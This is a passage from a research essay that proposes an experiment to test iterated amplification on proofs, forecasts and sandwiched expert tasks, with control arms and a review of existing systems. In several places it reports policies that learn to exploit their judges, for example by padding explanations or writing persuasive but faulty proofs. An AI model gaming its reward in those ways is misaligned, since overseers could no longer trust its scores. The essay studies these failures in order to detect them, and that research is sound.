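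Even with the objective restated, a model's help can still make people repeat its errors. In IDA, that help comes from X, the model that H's answers are meant to improve. In Shi and colleagues' data, people corrected Gemini on 13.2% of all questions when working alone and on about 8% with delegation. If X had the same effect on H, H would make about two fifths fewer corrections for X to learn from.

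IDA gives H a more active role than these raters had, because H decides what to ask and puts the answer together. Shi and colleagues suggest changes that would make people more active, such as having them record their own judgment before they see the model's. They also suggest showing evidence without a verdict, because an earlier fact-checking study found that people then relied on the model more appropriately.

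## What experiment would be a real test of amplification?

Christiano suggested settling his disagreement with Yudkowsky by experiment. Researchers have since built many loops that train a model on a model's judgments, but the gains usually have more than one possible explanation. A test of amplification has to rule out the possibilities that a stronger model or an answer key supplied the knowledge, that the policy fooled its judge, or that training brought out an ability the policy already had.

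### Six conditions

The definition of IDA implies most of what such a test needs. The following list is a synthesis, because Christiano and colleagues described a method and didn't set out criteria for recognising it elsewhere:

1. No stronger model or hidden answer key supplies knowledge during training. In IDA, the objective comes only from the way H splits questions and combines answers.
2. The judge is the current policy plus help that the researchers specify in advance, just as the composite consists of H and copies of the current X.
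3. The policy with help does better than the policy alone in every round. The help may be inefficient, but once it stops making a difference, the policy has nothing more to learn from it.
4. The loop runs for several rounds, and each round's policy becomes the basis of the next judge.
5. The researchers know the truth but use it only for measurement.
6. The final policy does better than the first judge could have taught it to do. Otherwise the later rounds added nothing.

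In a real test of amplification, no new knowledge about the task may enter once the loop is running. The policy can start with some knowledge, since every language model has learned from human writing. Someone also has to write the judging instructions, which serve as H.

The 2018 toy experiments came close to meeting all six conditions, but H had a perfect method and true basic facts. We don't yet know whether a language model can do the same with an imperfect method.

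### A design based on written proofs

Proofs suit the test because a model can judge a proof in ordinary prose, while Lean, a formal proof checker, can separately establish whether it is correct. Each round would have five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 proofs of each training theorem.
2. Copies of the same policy judge the proofs with help. One copy splits a proof into steps, others check each step several times, and others decide whether each reported fault is real. A proof scores 1 if no fault survives and 0 otherwise.
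3. GRPO updates the policy on these scores.
4. The new policy takes over all the judging roles, with the same instructions and the same amount of computation.
5. On a separate set of theorems, Lean measures the accuracy of the policy alone and of the proofs that the helped judge picks out. The people running the training don't see these results until the end.

This is roughly DeepSeekMath-V2 without the experts' scores. The secrecy in the last step matters because researchers' choices can bring information about the correct answers into training. Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts and could tell which one the policy hadn't learned to exploit only by using their formal checker. Choosing a prompt that way uses ground truth, so the instructions have to be final before the first round.

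Let P_t be the accuracy of the policy alone in round t, and A_t the accuracy of the proofs that the helped judge selects. The third condition requires A_t > P_t in every round. The sixth requires the final P to exceed C, the most that the first judge could achieve. A reasonable estimate of C is the higher of two numbers:

- the accuracy when the first judge chooses from a very large number of the starting policy's proofs
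- the peak accuracy of a policy trained with the first judge throughout

Suppose the policy starts at 20%, the first judge's selections reach 33%, and a policy trained on that judge's verdicts peaks at 38%. The full loop must finish above 38% to count as amplification. Researchers have to measure this peak, C, because they can't infer it from the judge's own ability. For example, training with GPT-4o as the judge improved a policy that was already better at integration than GPT-4o.

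The judge's progress needs to be measured separately. Arunkumar and colleagues trained policies on flawed scores while an exact program graded every answer. Before training, they measured each flawed score's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. A score that looked only at the final decision had an error of 0.504, no better than chance. The score that policies learned to exploit by padding had an error of 0.208. In the proof experiment, researchers could measure the judge's selection error every round, both on a fixed set of proofs with planted faults and on the policy's latest proofs, because the judge may improve on the fixed set while failing to keep up with the policy's new proofs.

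### Errors in the hidden checker

Lean accepts only formal code, so a separate model has to translate each written proof. The translator is used only for measurement, not for training, but its mistakes could distort the results.

*Turing Agent* (2026) points out that Lean only checks a proof against the statement it receives, so a separate check is needed to confirm that the statement matches the original claim. The experiment can avoid most of this problem by using theorems that people have already stated in Lean.

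The translator may also fail on a correct proof. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that uses Lean to check students' written proofs. Experts rated 56 of 137 proofs fully correct. The system marked 11 of those as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, but it rarely passed a faulty proof. At that rate, if a policy's real accuracy doubled from 20% to 40%, the checker would report a rise from about 15% to 29%. The improvement would still be visible unless training also changed the policy's style and made its proofs easier or harder to translate. To detect such a change, experts should grade a sample of proofs from every round.

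A very capable translator can cause the opposite error by filling in a step that the written proof left out. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving the translator proofs with a step removed. In practice, formal and written correctness don't always coincide. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), only submissions with Lean formalisations had code that graders judged correct. But among submissions with code, those that used symbolic computation instead of Lean had the highest share of correct written proofs (52%).

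Another way to check the policy's proofs doesn't require translating them. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 written proofs, then trained models on those labels to check written proofs directly. These models outperformed models trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks. A model like this could cross-check the translated results, but it is itself a judge, so it might accept flawed proofs from the policy.

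### Control arms with equal computation

The same starting policy would train in five ways:

| Arm | Source of the reward | What a comparison with the full loop tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | The current policy with help | |
| Frozen judge | The starting policy with help, in every round | Whether rebuilding the judge matters |
| Unhelped self-judge | The current policy after one reading | Whether the help matters |
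| Uninformative reward | The helped judge's scores, shuffled among the 16 proofs | How much training achieves without any judgment |
| Real checker | Lean's verdicts on the translated proofs | How far the loop falls short of ground truth |

Arms that need less computation per proof should get more proofs and more training, so that all arms use the same total computation. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used a control of this kind in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. They trained a judge to imitate a copy of itself that could see the reference solution, then trained a policy that received the judge's feedback. The policy's first-attempt accuracy on hard mathematics problems, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Using the same extra computation for ordinary reinforcement learning gained nothing, so longer training alone couldn't explain the rise.

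The experiment needs an arm with an uninformative reward because even random rewards can improve performance. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during training. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The theorems should therefore be newer than the policy's training data.

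*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that random rewards can produce gains even on freshly generated problems. When random strings replaced the questions but the prompt still asked the model to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without that instruction, no run got above 23%. In another experiment, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. One impressive run of the full loop would therefore prove little, so each arm needs many runs.

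Shuffling the judge's scores is a fairer control than drawing random numbers. When all 16 proofs get the same score, random numbers would still produce an update, even if they differed only slightly, as Gwak and Ritter (2026) point out in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. Shuffling leaves those scores identical, so there is no update. The shuffled arm also does as much judging as the full loop.

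### What each result would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Lean's measure keeps rising, the helped judge keeps its lead over the policy, and the full loop finishes above C and above the unhelped and shuffled arms | Amplification |
| The judge's scores rise while Lean's measure stalls or falls | Exploitation |
| Lean's measure rises, but the shuffled arm does as well | Elicitation of existing ability |
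| Lean's measure rises, but the frozen-judge arm does as well | Learning from the first judge |

Training may only elicit existing abilities even when the trained model beats the shuffled arm. Researchers check for this by giving both the original and the trained model k attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of solving it in 8 attempts and a 47% chance in 64. If the original model catches up when k is large, training has mainly made its existing solutions more frequent.

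In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for several rounds on its own short programs for editing text, using an exact checker and no stronger model. The trained model did better than the original with 8 attempts per task, but with 64 the original overtook it in all four training runs. Strozzi calls this result "amplification" and reserves "compounding" for new ability, so "Amplifies" in the title means elicitation, not amplification in IDA's sense.

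Strozzi also found that, given more attempts, the original model could often solve tasks on which it had scored zero, so an improvement from zero doesn't prove a new ability. Strozzi cites ProRL as the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. In ProRL, much longer training produced solutions to problems that the original model never solved.

The proof experiment could also have a mixed result, in which the full loop finishes above C but below the starting policy when that policy gets thousands of attempts and Lean picks out the correct proofs. The trained policy would then write few proofs that were previously out of reach, but its judge would have learned to recognise good proofs that the first judge missed. That would still be valuable for tasks without a checker, because a correct answer among thousands of attempts is useful only if it can be identified.

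The test should also run for longer than most published loops, because slow-growing exploits may take ten rounds or more to show.

### Forecasting, where the truth arrives late

Christiano and colleagues listed long-term prediction among the tasks for which people can't supply a training signal. It makes a good second domain because the outcomes haven't happened yet during training, so nobody can leak them.

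The policy would forecast events over the following six months, giving a probability and its reasoning for each. The helped judge could check how often similar events have happened, what is different this time, and whether the forecasts contradict each other. Forecasts would contradict each other if, for example, they made a party more likely to win an election by ten points than to win it at all. Before any outcomes are known, every saved version of the policy would forecast the same new questions from the same documents. The real-checker arm would have to train on older questions whose answers became known after the policy's original training data ended.

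A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.22 for a forecast of 60%. Because chance affects single outcomes so much, it would take about 340 independent questions of this kind to distinguish the two forecasters with reasonable confidence. Real questions often depend on the same events, so the experiment would need many more.

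### Sandwiching

For medical advice and similar work, experts can take the place of the hidden checker. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed "sandwiching" a model between people less capable than it at a task and people more capable. The less capable group tries to get expert-level work out of the model. In the comments on the post, Cotra agreed with a commenter that no data from the experts should enter training.

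In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental protocol with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are satisfied, and experts then grade the result. In the outer loop, researchers improve the method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt without expert feedback. The instructions in the proof experiment have to be fixed in advance for the same reason.

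In their first, simpler experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. People had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
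| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, as IDA requires of H and X. But this was a single amplification step with no distillation, since the model was never trained on the joint answers. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group of five for doing far better than the others. A test of IDA would train the model on the joint answers and then have it help the same people with harder questions, with experts grading only at the end.

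Later studies suggest that the advantage is hard to reproduce with more accurate models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies, the second with more committed participants and unrestricted web searches. In both, structured help did no better overall than simply consulting the model. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people were more accurate than the model only where its confidence was low.

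*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwiching protocol to open-ended work. A non-expert guides a model in writing software requirements, and an expert who was not involved evaluates the document. Sandwiching no longer works once no expert is better than the model. For tasks that no single expert can judge, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines weak signals from specialists in different fields to estimate a model's accuracy.

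### How existing systems score

No language-model system in the table below meets all six conditions. One of these systems is *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), in which a model samples several solutions to questions without known answers, checks them itself, and trains on the result. The method uses no teacher or tools, and it improved accuracy in mathematics, science and coding for models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

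| System | No outside knowledge | Judge is the current policy with help | Help beats the policy every round | Judge rebuilt over several rounds | Truth used only for measurement | Ends above the first judge's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA on toy problems (2018) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Except for basic facts | Yes |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | After the first stage | Little help | Not measured | Two rounds | No checker | Not tested |
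| Majority voting | Yes | Yes | Only at first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simonds and colleagues | Yes | No, frozen copy | Not measured | No | Except for choosing the prompt | Not tested |
| Compute as Teacher | No | Partly | Only at first | No | No checker | Not tested |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | In the last two rounds | Yes | Not reported | Yes | No, experts' scores trained the judge | Not tested |
| Wu and Raghunathan | No | No, frozen judge | One round | No | No | Not tested |
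| *Self-Verified Distillation* | Yes | Self-checking | Single stage | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges | No | No | Not applicable | No | Reference judge only | Not tested |

Majority voting meets the conditions for setting up the loop but fails on results, because updating the votes worked no better than fixing them in advance. DeepSeekMath-V2 has strong results, but its set-up leaves their source unclear. Experts graded its competition proofs, but its own final judge scored the proofs for 91 in-house problems and the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, and those scores can't distinguish better proofs from more persuasive ones.

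If DeepSeek has kept the models from before and after the two rounds without human labels, experts could still run part of the missing test cheaply by grading both models' proofs and verdicts.

### Would success with proofs carry over?

A sceptic could accept a positive result for proofs and still doubt that it applies to research plans or medical advice. A bad research plan may have no single faulty step, and open-ended work involves value judgments. One commenter on Cotra's post compared the problem to that of a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for, and the lawyer knows the law. The commenter thinks people still have no good way to combine that knowledge after centuries of practice.

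Cotra is more optimistic. If the same tools worked in several domains and for people at different levels of ability, without using the experts' knowledge, she sees no particular reason for them to fail once a model slightly surpasses the best people. Her argument requires success in several domains, so success on proofs alone wouldn't be enough.

The direct evidence for transfer is modest. Gwak and Ritter trained a small model by majority vote on 30 mathematics problems without answers, with an added reward based on the model's own word probabilities. They report gains of 1.24 points in judging whether solutions were correct and 0.76 points on questions about scientific research, though the model was not trained on either task.

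Bad habits may carry over more easily than improvements. Arunkumar and colleagues trained policies on invented access-control rules, then tested them on 14 real ones. The policy that had learned to pad its explanations kept padding them. The policy trained on the exact score did not get worse, but it made no significant gain.

Researchers would learn more from a failure than from a success. Proofs are among the easiest open-ended answers to judge in small pieces, so a loop that stalls on proofs is unlikely to work on research plans. If the loop succeeds, the next step is to repeat the test where faults are harder to confirm, first on forecasts and then on medical advice in a sandwiching setup.

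### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai has asked what it would mean if amplification has a limit. Language models have learned from nearly all human writing, yet companies seem to improve them mainly by training with checkers. If models can't be amplified indefinitely, the cause could be a limit of the models, of human reasoning (in which case even HCH, the endless tree of people, would never have worked), or of reasoning itself.

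Several people replied that today's models are at least part of the problem. One called their deficiency fixable, and another pointed out that brains keep learning as they work. The first also questioned the contrast with training that uses checkers, since in much of that training a model works something out slowly and then learns to do it quickly, which is close to IDA. A third agreed but argued that this requires a good sense of which lines of thought are promising. In this person's view, checkable examples from mathematics and programming can teach that sense up to roughly the human range and somewhat beyond, but not without limit.

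Amplification may fail because of how humans reason, if people can't split hard problems into pieces that others can solve separately. Someone who thinks about a problem for a month builds up intuitions that are hard to pass on in a short written answer, and no one in HCH spends that long on a problem.

The reply about reasoning was that it can make existing evidence easier to use but can't make up for missing evidence. The number 8,051 already determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people have to calculate to find them. Mao and colleagues distinguish Shannon information, which includes everything the data determine, from V-information, which includes only what a limited reasoner can extract. Computation can raise V-information towards Shannon information but not beyond it. This limit is severe in chaotic systems such as the weather. If errors in the starting measurements double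 every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days.

Experiments with closed loops are consistent with this reply but don't prove it. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change fell by 55%, and a single outside check in the third round made the work start changing again. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a loop that trained on its own conclusions stayed at about 54% accuracy, while one with random outside checks reached 99%. But that task was to discover a hidden rule, which required observations, so the result doesn't show that a loop must stall when the answer already follows from what the model knows.

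The proof and forecasting experiments could help separate the three answers. If the loop kept improving at proofs but levelled off at forecasts, missing evidence would be the likely cause, because proving a theorem requires no evidence beyond the axioms. If it stalled at proofs too, researchers could give people the same small judging tasks. If people did them well, the problem would be the models. If people also missed faults that a mathematician finds by reading the whole proof, the problem would be how the work was split.
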